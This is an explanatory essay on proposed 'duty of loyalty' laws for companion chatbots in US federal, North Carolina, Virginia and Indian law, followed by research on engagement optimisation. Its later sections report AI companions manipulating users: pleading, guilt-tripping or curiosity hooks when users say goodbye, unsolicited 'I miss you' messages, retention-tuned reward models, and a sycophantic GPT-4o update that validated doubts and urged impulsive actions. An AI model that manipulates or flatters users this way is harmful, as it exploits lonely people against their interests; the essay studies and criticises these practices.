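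The bill also addressed the conflict between users and shareholders that Khan and Pozen raised, by providing that the duty to consumers would override any duty to a company's owners. If Tuch is right, this provision was unnecessary, because directors must already ensure that the company obeys the law. It also might not have worked, because American courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to directors' duties, and many technology companies are incorporated in Delaware.

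Anyone injured by a violation could sue for damages or an order stopping the practice, and the state attorney general could also enforce the bill. At a New York State Senate hearing in 2019, Zachary Hecht of the industry group Tech NYC opposed the privacy bill while supporting a separate one, the SHIELD Act.

### Harm under the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act

U.S. Senator Maria Cantwell's bill, the *Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act* (2021), has a section headed "Duty of loyalty" that forbids deceptive and harmful data practices. A practice is harmful if it causes, or is likely to cause, financial, physical or reputational injury, an offensive intrusion into someone's private affairs, or "other substantial injury".

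The last category gives the teacher an argument that the Data Care Act's provision on physical and financial harm does not. Serious depression or isolation could be a substantial injury, and a regulator could act as soon as such an injury was likely. But the FTC has traditionally been reluctant to treat emotional distress alone as substantial injury under its existing power over unfair practices, and a court might read the same words in the bill the same way. The bill would probably cover a companion that caused a recognised mental illness, but probably not one that made a woman give up her choir.

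The duty also has little to do with loyalty and is in substance consumer protection law. Breach doesn't depend on whether the company gained anything or had a conflict of interest. A careless company could breach the duty even if it made no money from its mistake, while one that profited from a serious conflict would comply if nobody could show a likely injury.

Hartzog and Richards made a similar criticism in *We're so close to getting data loyalty right*, written for the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, in June 2022. They objected that both Cantwell's bill and the Data Care Act require some harm beyond the disloyalty itself, although ordinary fiduciary law does not. The objection matters especially for companion AI because the provider's motive may be easier to prove from its records than the effect on any one user's life.

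The bill would also exempt small businesses, defined as those with annual revenue of no more than $25 million that handle fewer than 100,000 people's data and earn less than half their revenue from transferring data. The companion products that Appfigures counted in 2025 together earned about $120 million, so at most four of them could have earned more than $25 million. For most companion apps, coverage would therefore depend on how many users they have.

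### A loyalty title without a duty of loyalty

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act had support from both parties and came closer to becoming law. Schatz wrote to its negotiators in June 2022 asking them to include a duty of loyalty, and the bill's first title was called "Duty of Loyalty." A House committee recommended passage in its report on the bill, *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023).

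Richards and colleagues point out that the title contains no general duty to be loyal. The title has four sections, according to the text on GovInfo, the federal government's document site. One limits companies to handling data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate for the requested service or for one of 17 permitted purposes. Another, headed "Loyalty duties", restricts the use of Social Security numbers and sensitive data. A third requires companies to reduce privacy risks when they design products. The fourth forbids companies to charge people more or give them worse service for exercising their privacy rights, with an exception for "bona fide loyalty programs", meaning discount cards and similar rewards.

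The teacher asked for a companion, so the provider could process her messages to supply one. It could also use her chats to "enhance" the product, which from the provider's point of view includes making the companion persuade more people to renew their subscriptions. As long as they were not advertisements, it could send her messages that she would reasonably anticipate, possibly including a notification that her companion missed her.

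The design section does not clearly help her either. It singles out "substantial privacy risks", which include physical and economic injury, discrimination and highly offensive intrusions, but not emotional harm or dependence. A regulator could argue that the section's general reference to privacy risks covers more than these, but the waiting line reveals nothing about her to anyone.

Some of the bill's specific rules would still have protected companion users. The bill treats religion as sensitive data and bars companies from using sensitive data for advertising, even for their own products. A provider could not have used a user's faith to decide how to advertise a subscription to them. The title would have stopped some disloyal uses of what users confide, but it would have done little to limit the companion's emotional hold on them.

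India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, enacted in 2023, uses the word "fiduciary" but requires even less loyalty. It defines a "data fiduciary" as anyone who decides why and how to process personal data (a "controller" in European law). Data fiduciaries need consent or another permitted ground for processing, and must keep data secure, report breaches and erase data they no longer need. The Act does not generally require them to avoid conflicts of interest or put people's interests ahead of their own. The rule closest to a duty of loyalty bars them from processing children's data in ways likely to damage the children's well-being. If the teacher lived in Mumbai and had consented to the use of her data, her provider would be a data fiduciary but could keep telling her that her companion had been waiting all day.

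### What became of the bills

| Bill | Duty | Harm threshold | Enforcer | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Care Act (2018, reintroduced 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025) | Not to use data for the provider's benefit and to the user's detriment | Material physical or financial harm, or unexpected and highly offensive use | FTC and states | Earlier versions lapsed; 2025 version referred to Senate committee |
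| New York Privacy Act (2019 and 2021 Assembly versions) | To act in consumers' best interests regardless of the company's own | None for the general duty; same as the Data Care Act for the specific ban | State attorney general and injured individuals | Not enacted |
| Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act (2021) | Not to engage in deceptive or harmful data practices | Actual or likely injury, including "other substantial injury", or offensive intrusion | FTC, states and individuals | Lapsed |
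| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | Specific data rules, with no general duty | None for the main limits on data use | FTC, states and, after a delay, individuals | Approved in House committee; lapsed |

New York's original Senate bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *NY S05642* (2019). Richards and colleagues cite a later version, the *New York Privacy Act* (New York State Senate, 2023), as one of the bills centred on loyalty. The state Senate passed it, but its last recorded step was referral to an Assembly committee in June 2024.

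Negotiators in Congress tried again in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act, which gave loyalty less prominence. The version that the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) published that September has sections on data minimisation and privacy by design, but no loyalty heading. The earlier bill's loyalty title had contained no general duty, so companion users lost little protection when the heading was dropped. *APRA Section by Section* (2024) explains that consumers could have sued under the new bill, as could the FTC and the states, but Congress did not pass it either.

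The Data Care Act has kept its duty of loyalty each time it has been reintroduced. According to Quiver Quantitative's *Data Care Act of 2025* (2025), Schatz introduced the latest version on 18 December 2025 with 12 co-sponsors, none of them Republican. The summary on Congress Docket gives the same harm threshold as in 2021, so the bill still does not mention emotional harm, even though companion chatbots had become widely used by the time it was reintroduced. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Quiver Quantitative lists no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

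A newer bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SECURE Data Act* (2026), gives consent a large role. It would require companies to get consent before processing sensitive data, and a parent's consent before processing a teenager's. Consent rules could help someone who doesn't want a provider to store details of her health, but they do much less for the teacher, who willingly tells her companion she is lonely so that it will respond.

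Schatz has also introduced a bill specifically for chatbots. In his office's announcement, *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill to Protect Kids on AI Chatbot Platforms*, Senator Adam Schiff, who supports the bill, names emotional dependency as a harm to young users, alongside self-harm and exploitation.

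## The North Carolina and Virginia bills on chatbot loyalty

Legislators in North Carolina and Virginia have written duties of loyalty specifically for chatbots. Both states' bills address emotional dependence, which the general privacy bills left out. North Carolina's bills would bar providers from designing chatbots in ways that go against their users' interests. Virginia's bill originally used the term "loyalty" for a list of safety tasks. A committee version contained an actual duty of loyalty, but the state Senate passed a version without one six days later.

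### North Carolina's general duty

Senator Jim Burgin, a Republican, filed SB 624 in March 2025. A year later it was still in the Senate's Rules committee, according to *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (Rodgers, 2026), a post for the *Wake Forest Law Review*. Burgin then introduced a nearly identical bill, SB 963, which the Senate sent to the same committee on 4 May 2026.

The North Carolina General Assembly's SB 624, *AI Chatbots* (2025), has two parts. The first would require a state licence for any chatbot that "deals substantially with health information", which includes information about mental health. To keep the licence, a provider would have to show in peer-reviewed, controlled trials that its chatbot works. State inspectors could examine the provider's source code, models and testing records. A companion sold for emotional support might well need a licence, though the bill does not define "substantially".

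The second part contains the duty of loyalty, which forbids a provider to process data or design chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict with trusting parties' best interests". A trusting party is any user who gives the provider personal information, even involuntarily. Users would not have to prove that they trusted the company or that it had undertaken to look after them, which was the hardest point to establish against Luka, Replika's owner.

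North Carolina's bill defines a user's best interests as those affected when the user entrusts a provider with "data, labor, or attention". Of these, attention matters most for companion AI. The retired teacher's companion, for example, tells her it has been waiting for her all day, a line its provider chose to increase renewals. The bill has no harm threshold like the Data Care Act's, and she has plainly entrusted the provider with her attention in the evenings.

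The definition identifies which interests count but not what would serve them. It also leaves open whether a court should consider this particular woman or a reasonable user, which the model law by Richards and colleagues settles. The provider would argue that any conflict is not significant because she enjoys the conversations. She would reply that the provider chose the line for its effect on renewals. She should win if she could prove that, but she might have to find the evidence herself, because the inspectors' powers in the first part of the bill cover only licensed health chatbots.

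### Seven subsidiary duties

The bill spells out the general duty in seven subsidiary ones:

- Emergencies: a provider must detect, respond to and report situations in which users say they intend to harm themselves or others, and must put users' safety ahead of its other interests.
- Emotional dependence: it must detect and prevent users' emotional dependence on the chatbot.
- Identity: it must make clear that the chatbot is artificial whenever this is not apparent.
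- Influence: it may not use data or design to steer users towards results that are against their best interests.
- Collection: it may collect only the minimum information needed for a legitimate purpose.
- Personalisation: it must be loyal to users' best interests when it uses personal information to tailor content.
- Gatekeeping: it must protect those interests when it gives governments or other outsiders access to users or their data.

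The last four duties have the same names as duties in Richards and colleagues' model law. The bill omits the model law's fifth duty, on mediation between users, and adds the three that concern chatbots.

North Carolina's duties on influence and personalisation are vaguer than the model's because they mostly repeat the best-interests standard. A duty to personalise loyally gives little guidance to a provider unsure what its users' best interests require. The model's ban on "unfair, deceptive or abusive" design at least uses terms that regulators have applied before.

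### Preventing emotional dependence

The duty on emotional dependence matters most for companion AI. It requires providers to have "reasonably effective systems" to detect and prevent dependence, and to put the user's psychological wellbeing ahead of their own interest in "user engagement or retention". That wording covers the conflicts of interest created by both advertising and subscriptions.

The duty applies to chatbots designed to create social connections, hold extended conversations that mimic human interaction, or provide emotional support or companionship. ChatGPT would probably qualify under the second description. Courts would also consider how people use the product, so a provider could not avoid the duty by calling its chatbot a productivity tool.

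Suppose a provider tests a version of its companion that suggests calling a friend once a conversation has lasted an hour. Users become less isolated, but renewals fall by 3%. A duty of care might let the provider weigh the lost revenue against the benefit. Under this clause, the provider could not use the lost revenue as a reason to reject the change, though it could still reject it if the suggestion annoyed users and did them no good. This priority rule makes the clause a demanding duty of loyalty, because the provider has to give up income when its users' wellbeing requires it.

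The clause is harder to defend where it requires providers to *prevent* dependence, a term neither SB 624 nor SB 963 defines. People buy companions partly to rely on them, so a strict regulator could treat a successful companion as a violation, though "reasonably effective" means one dependent user would not prove a breach.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, criticises the whole duty on similar grounds. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* calls the duty's language vague and undefined by existing case law. It predicts that providers will overcorrect to avoid liability and make companions harder to use, for minors or perhaps for everyone. ITIF would rather states require disclosures, restrict reward systems that encourage people to spend more time online, and involve licensed professionals in designing mental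 health chatbots.

ITIF's prediction is plausible, because the easiest way to prevent attachment is to make the companion cold. Doing so suddenly could itself breach the clause by distressing users who were already attached, but a nervous provider might not read the clause that way. The complaint about case law is weaker, because courts have long dealt with conflicts of interest, even if never in a case about a chatbot.

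SB 963, the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots* (2026), would reduce the uncertainty by requiring the state's Department of Justice to write rules for the whole bill, including the loyalty duty. The Department could use the rules to define emotional dependence. But the rules are due by 1 January 2027, the day the duty would take effect, so providers might have no time to adapt.

### Where the North Carolina text conflicts with itself

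Both bills state the duty of loyalty as a flat prohibition, but a later section provides that the duties between a provider and its users "shall be established through a terms of service agreement", to which the user must actively consent. A provider could argue that it owes nothing until the user accepts, or that its terms define what loyalty means. SB 963 forbids any waiver of the "rights and remedies" in its enforcement section, but the duty is in a different section. SB 624's ban on waivers is weaker still, because it refers only to "this subsection", which contains no other rights. The most sensible reading is that the terms must describe duties the statute has already imposed, and adding a sentence that says so would remove the doubt.

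The privacy rules create a more serious problem. Before storing or analysing what users say, a provider would have to de-identify it by removing everything that links a user to a particular interaction. But dependence usually shows in how one person behaves over weeks or months, so a provider would need to follow individual users. It could do this with pseudonyms, but it would have to connect a pseudonym to an account before it could help anyone. Read literally, the rule would also stop a companion from remembering what a widower told it about his late wife the day before, which few users would consider loyal.

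The rules on keeping chats also conflict. Providers must store conversations without sensitive information for at least 60 days, but chatbots used for certain purposes, including mental health support, must have messages that delete themselves after 30 days. A mental health app would apparently have to keep a chat about football for at least 60 days and also delete it after 30.

The bills cover any company that provides a chatbot in North Carolina and has either more than $100,000 in annual revenue or more than 5,000 monthly users in the United States for at least half the year. A companion app charging $10 a month would reach the revenue threshold with about 830 subscribers. A threshold this low is defensible, since small apps can exploit lonely people as well as large ones can, and the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act would have exempted many small apps. But the revenue can come from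 any source, so a furniture shop with a customer service bot would owe its customers the general duty of loyalty, though probably not the duty on dependence.

Before talking to a chatbot, users would have to click to confirm that they understand it is not human, cannot feel "love or lust" and has no preferences. SB 624 would repeat this at the start of each session. SB 963 changed "session" to "interaction", which it does not define and which could mean every exchange of messages. People soon stop reading a notice they see every day. The notice also omits how the provider profits from the conversation, which is the fact a fiduciary would most need to disclose.

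### The amendment to HB 301

The duty came to a vote in June 2026 as part of an amendment to HB 301. That bill would bar children under 14 from opening accounts on social media apps that the state considers "addictive", as Kingdollar (2026) reports in *NC ban on ‘addictive’ social media for children under 14*. Sydney Batch, the leader of the Senate's Democrats, proposed the amendment, which repeated Burgin's loyalty duty almost word for word.

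Her text, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026), added a clause under which a surviving relative's damages could exceed $1,000 if a chatbot had assisted someone's suicide. The clause may have been unnecessary, because the bill already let injured people recover their actual losses when these were greater than $1,000, but it settles that a bereaved relative could claim more.

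The Senate voted 28 to 20 to table the amendment, which set it aside without a vote on its merits. Every Republican present voted to table it and every Democrat voted against tabling, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Roll Call Vote Transcript for Roll Call #572* (2026). Burgin, who had proposed the duty himself, voted to table the amendment. The Senate then passed HB 301 unanimously, after rejecting four Democratic amendments in all (Bass, 2026, *NC Senate OKs teen social media ban, Batch pushes to go further*).

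The vote is poor evidence of what senators thought about the duty of loyalty, because a senator could have supported the duty and objected to the rest of Batch's twelve-page amendment. The amendment would also have extended parental consent to 16- and 17-year-olds, made influencers disclose paid sponsorships, raised the penalties for sexually explicit AI images and set up a task force on AI in schools.

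### Virginia's five tasks

Senator Tara Durant, a Republican, introduced SB 796 in Virginia in January 2026. The original text, the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026), would have banned minors from dedicated companions and required providers to check users' ages. It placed the duty of loyalty on providers of "widely used" chatbots, meaning those with at least a million monthly users worldwide that minors in Virginia were reasonably likely to access. These providers would meet the duty by doing five things:

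- They would identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and take reasonable steps to reduce the dependence.
- They would show crisis information to users who expressed suicidal thoughts or were in an acute mental health crisis.
- They would not add features designed to help minors hide their use from their parents.
- They would not add features designed to make the chatbot put the interests of the provider, the developer or a third party above those of a minor.
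- They would take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from falsely claiming to be human.

Only the fourth task was a duty of loyalty in the usual sense, and it protected only minors. For adults, the bill was a list of safety requirements. The provider could keep telling the teacher that her companion had been waiting all day, as long as it also took reasonable steps against her dependence. Those steps would probably conflict with that message, but the bill did not require the provider to put her interests ahead of renewals.

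The coverage rule left adults with even less protection. The provider of a companion app that reliably kept minors out could argue that minors were unlikely to access it, and that the provider therefore owed no one a duty of loyalty. Many smaller apps would have been exempt anyway because they have fewer than a million monthly users.

### How SB 796 lost its duty of loyalty

A substitute offered in a Virginia Senate committee on 11 February was much stronger. Under it, a provider "owes a duty of loyalty to each user", adult or minor. It defined the duty as not placing the provider's interests "in material conflict with the interests of the user to the user's detriment". It also banned features designed to put engagement, revenue or retention ahead of users' wellbeing, giving session length, frequency of use and emotional engagement as examples. The duty applied to chatbots with at least 500,000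 monthly users worldwide.

This is the clearest duty of loyalty in any of the bills, though not the strictest, because a user must show some detriment. It covers the provider's own conflict of interest and directly describes engagement optimisation. The teacher's case would be straightforward if she had the provider's records, because the line was designed to increase retention at her expense. The substitute kept the duties on dependence, crises and false claims to be human, so a provider had to meet those as well as avoid the conflict.

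The committee approved the bill with a substitute by 14 votes to none. On 16 February the full Senate rejected that substitute by voice vote and adopted one from Durant instead, according to the bill tracker PRIA (2026). According to the Virginia General Assembly's text, Durant's version left out the duty of loyalty, the ban on features that favour engagement, and the requirement to check users' ages. It kept the three safety tasks and added notices every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human.

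That version passed the Senate 39 to 1 on 17 February. On 2 March a House committee postponed it until the 2027 session (Virginia House of Delegates, *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda*, 2026). A further substitute offered that day would have given the attorney general more power to investigate but would not have restored the duty of loyalty.

The same committee also postponed HB 635, a House bill on companion chatbots. Its sponsor, Delegate Michelle Maldonado, blamed the "chilling effect" of President Trump's executive order against state AI laws (Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly*, 2026). The order makes an exception for child safety, which gives states a reason to write rules for minors alone. A duty of loyalty to adults would have less protection from federal pressure.

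### What counts as dependence

All versions of SB 796 define emotional dependence, in nearly the same words, as a pattern of behaviour or statements showing that someone relies on a chatbot as "a primary source of emotional support or social connection". For example, a user might say that the chatbot is their main support, express distress at the prospect of losing it, or appear to be replacing human relationships with it.

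This gives providers something to look for, which North Carolina's bills do not, but it measures reliance rather than harm. People who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o could count as dependent because they were upset. So could an elderly man who cannot leave his house and whose nightly conversation with a chatbot is the best part of his day. Virginia's bill would require the provider to take reasonable steps to reduce his dependence even if he had nothing to replace the conversations with.

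*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model bill for state legislatures, written for three advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Fairplay. It adopts the same definition but adds a more useful one. It defines "compulsive usage" as persistent, repetitive use that significantly affects a major part of the user's life, such as socialising, sleeping or working. The teacher who gave up her choir could meet this definition, but the housebound man would not, unless he was losing sleep or something else he valued because of the chatbot. A duty to prevent dependence would be easier to justify if it used this test.

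The model bill does much less about dependence than its definitions suggest. Winters and colleagues' first version, from January, did not mention dependence, but it required providers to reduce risks to all users as the attorney general's rules directed. The June version requires providers to assess the risks of dependence and compulsive use and publish information about them every quarter. It also requires them to disable features that create an unreasonable risk, but only for users they know, or should know, are under 18. A provider could therefore publish evidence that its companion makes adults dependent without having to change the product.

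The model bill has no duty of loyalty. It treats chatbots as products and makes providers liable for injuries even if they took all reasonable care. This is stricter than a duty of loyalty once someone has been injured, but looser before then, because a provider may act on a conflict of interest as long as nobody can prove an injury.

### Detection and surveillance

The Senate had removed the duty of loyalty before the House committee heard from both sides on 2 March, so the testimony concerned the safety tasks. Mothers Against Media Addiction, a parents' group, supported SB 796 and said the problem lay in how companies design their products. The Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it, and the Software and Information Industry Association asked for a pause. Their statements are in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 03/02/2026 Communications, Technology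 and Innovation* (2026).

Both trade groups argued that providers could detect dependence only by building psychological profiles of their users, which would mean continuously monitoring tone and conversation patterns and keeping sensitive records that hackers or the police might obtain. The software association added that even mental health professionals find dependence hard to judge. The Family Online Safety Institute, which liked parts of the bill, also asked whether the rule would require more surveillance.

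The trade groups' objection to profiling is a good one, and it applies to North Carolina's duty too. A provider that identifies its dependent users also learns who is least likely to cancel. They overstated their other complaint, that the bill would hold providers strictly liable for whatever a chatbot said. The bill required "reasonable systems and processes", so one bad reply would not have been a violation.

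The model bill by Winters and colleagues forbids providers to infer users' emotional vulnerabilities beyond what a user's express request requires, but it exempts processing for safety. A provider that labelled someone dependent for safety reasons could apparently use the label later to time a renewal discount. The bill's ban on using chats for advertising might not stop this, because it covers only advertisements that someone pays the provider to show. A duty of loyalty would forbid the provider to use the label against the user, whatever the label's original purpose.

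Providers can also reduce dependence without identifying or profiling anyone. For example, they can stop training companions to plead with users who say goodbye. Virginia's committee text took this approach by banning features designed to favour engagement, though it also required detection. A bill that relied mainly on such a ban, and used detection only for signs of serious harm, would avoid much of the trade groups' objection.

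### Virginia's August 2026 study

Legislators referred SB 796 and HB 635 to the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), published in August, recommends reintroducing chatbot legislation but does not propose a duty of loyalty. It compares HB 635 with the version of SB 796 that reached the House, so it does not evaluate the duty the Senate had removed.

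The study finds little evidence yet that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. It still recommends acting now, because some users have suffered extreme harm and companies' voluntary measures have been inadequate. It also opposes a legal distinction between companion chatbots and other chatbots, since people use both for companionship and the risks come from the same features.

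It recommends that the law target those features. Its options include break reminders every two hours, a summary of time spent after each session, and a ban on designs that make it harder to leave than to stay. By default, chatbots would flatter users less and would not imitate empathy or engage in romance. Adults could turn on the intimate features through an account. Providers would file risk assessments with the state's behavioural health department, and the attorney general would investigate violations and impose penalties.

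These rules have practical advantages over a duty of loyalty. An inspector can check for a break reminder without reading a company's emails, and adults keep the choice that North Carolina's duty to prevent dependence might take away. JCOTS also admits that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law, which is a reason to prefer rules that are easy to check.

The teacher, however, would probably turn on the intimate features, because she wants a companion. The provider would then have to remind her to take breaks and let her leave easily, but none of the study's options would clearly stop it from choosing her companion's affectionate lines because they increase renewals.

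## Companion apps tuned for engagement and what loyalty would forbid

The retired teacher's provider deliberately chose the companion's line about waiting all day. But engagement optimisation can also lead a companion to exploit loneliness without anyone at the company deciding that it should. A provider can measure how users respond to different replies and have software favour the ones that keep them talking.

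### Chai's retention experiment

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Its researchers published an early and unusually detailed account of tuning these chatbots for engagement, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). They began by choosing metrics. One was mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a session. Another was retention, the share of new users who use the app a given number of days after their first conversation. Companies usually care most about retention after thirty days, but it takes a month to measure, so the researchers used conversation length as a quick substitute.

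They then identified engaging replies by what users did next, because paying people to rate replies would have been slow and expensive. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. A K of two worked better than one, and higher values brought no further gain. They also labeled whether the user had pressed a button to get a different reply.

They trained a small reward model on millions of these examples. It scored each possible reply by the probability that the user would respond in the desired way, given the conversation so far. The chatbot was GPT-J, a small open model, fine-tuned on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed only the one with the highest score.

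Irvine and colleagues checked the results with A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives different users different versions of a product. One test followed new users for thirty days and compared three reward models with a version that had none.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
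| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative. If 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been using the app on day 30, the best reward model would have raised that to about 13.

The longest conversations and the best retention came from different reward models. Avoiding replies that users rejected improved retention about twice as much as prolonging conversations did, so some of the gain probably came from giving people a chatbot they liked better. Speed also mattered, since adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. Higher engagement therefore does not prove manipulation. But Irvine and colleagues did not measure loneliness or dependence, so their results do not show whether the people who stayed were better off.

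In this experiment the reward model only chose among the chatbot's drafts. Irvine and colleagues planned to use it to retrain the chatbot as well, then retrain both models in turn on the new conversations.

### Personas, memory and messages that bring users back

A provider can also increase engagement without training the model, by changing the character it tells the model to play or what the companion remembers. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, suggest that a companion that seems anxious about being left, or in need of protection, may make people feel responsible for it. They quote a Replika user who felt negligent for having created something whose existence depended on their conversations. They present these links as hypotheses for others to test, but note that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion popular in China, explicitly optimised it for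 engagement.

Messages can also bring users back after they have left. Claypool describes companions that send "I miss you" when someone has not opened the app for a while. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) recounts a test of Replika by the researcher Claire Boine. Within three minutes of her downloading the app, the companion messaged her to say it missed her and offered a selfie. Although she had set the app to friendship mode, the picture was suggestive, and she had to subscribe to see it unblurred.

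Most of what is known about companies' practices since 2023 comes from tests like Boine's, journalists, and what the companies choose to disclose. Claypool reports that average daily use of Character.AI has been as high as 93 minutes, 18 minutes more than TikTok. The figure does not show how the company achieved that level of engagement.

### What companions say to goodbyes

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which clearly signals to the provider that they want to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat logs, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations.

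They then tested how six companion apps responded to farewells. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and said goodbye. Two people judged whether each response to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of responses were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative responses.

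The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other companions implied that they would be hurt if the user left, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, described physically holding the user back, or ignored the goodbye.

The audit shows how often these responses occur but not why. Four messages are too few for a companion to have learned anything about a particular user, so the behaviour must come from the model, the persona or the app's settings. It might result from engagement optimisation, melodramatic fiction in the training data, or characters that other users wrote. Chai had published a method for increasing engagement but still had the lowest rate of the five. A regulator would need a provider's internal records to tell a deliberate tactic from an accident.

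De Freitas and colleagues next tested whether the tactics keep people talking. They had 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and then choose whether to leave. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. They stayed for 63 seconds when it "grabbed" their arm, and for 42 seconds when it pleaded that it existed only for them.

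Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while anger led people to answer the cruder tactics. Enjoyment explained none of it. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative message, three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it did not depend on an established bond.

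In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 74 after the arm-grabbing and 70 after the pleading, but only 43 after the curiosity hook. Competition may therefore discourage the crudest tactics but not the most effective one. De Freitas said in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation and that regulators might want to define which such tactics are acceptable. His participants did rate the hook as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they were no more inclined to leave.

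The experiments used short conversations with paid strangers, and staying an extra minute and a half does not amount to dependence. They matter for loyalty because the users had already said they wanted to leave. Providers usually defend engagement by saying that people choose to stay, but that defence is weak when people have just chosen to leave and do not enjoy the extra time any more than they would have otherwise.

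### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users than to be honest. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The cause was partly a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies, which OpenAI said it had begun using in training (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI said this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that ChatGPT's memory strengthened the effect and that OpenAI had no targeted test for excessive friendliness. In an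 earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The *New York Times*, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reported a commercial motive beyond giving people what they liked. According to Slashdot's summary of the investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about that spring's model but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The newspaper also found, according to The Decoder, that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success.

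The *Times* also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The update cannot account for all of these crises. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began receiving strange emails from enthralled users in March, before the update came out in late April.

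OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about whether people finish what they came to do. The company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, on the theory that people come back to useful products. That theory is reasonable for a tool but less so for a companion, because people also return to a companion they depend on.

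### Dependence, loneliness and wellbeing

The best long-term study of companion users so far, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively, used them more for companionship or told them more about themselves tended to keep doing so. This continued use was associated with lower wellbeing, and the association was explained mainly by spending less time with other people in person.

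The associations are tiny. Initial use that was one standard deviation more intense was associated, through continued use, with wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. That is equivalent to less than half a point on an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use and time with other people in the same follow-up survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were seeing less of their friends. A few people could still have been seriously harmed even though the average association was small, and a survey of this size would probably miss that.

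The researchers also found that people who used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to be using them a year later, but people who used them mainly for companionship were not. A provider that wants to keep users would therefore do better to increase usage than to attract people who want company.

Claypool describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT with nearly 1,000 participants. Those who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, saw other people less and were more emotionally dependent on it. However, participants chose how long to spend with it, so lonelier people may have talked more.

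Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* discusses experiments in the *Journal of Consumer Research* that also found evidence of benefit. In one, talking to GPT-3 for 15 minutes reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger online. People who watched YouTube or sat with their thoughts did not become less lonely. In another, people who talked to GPT-4 every day for a week reported less loneliness on most days than people who did not.

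A trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts trained to treat mental illness, found that it improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders over four weeks. Tappin points out that the comparison group was on a waiting list, which can itself make people feel worse. The result also supports well-designed therapy software more than it supports companion apps in general.

### Compared with what?

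Tappin mainly argues that a chatbot's effect depends on what people would otherwise be doing. A nightly conversation may be good for someone who would have watched videos alone and bad for someone who would have met a friend.

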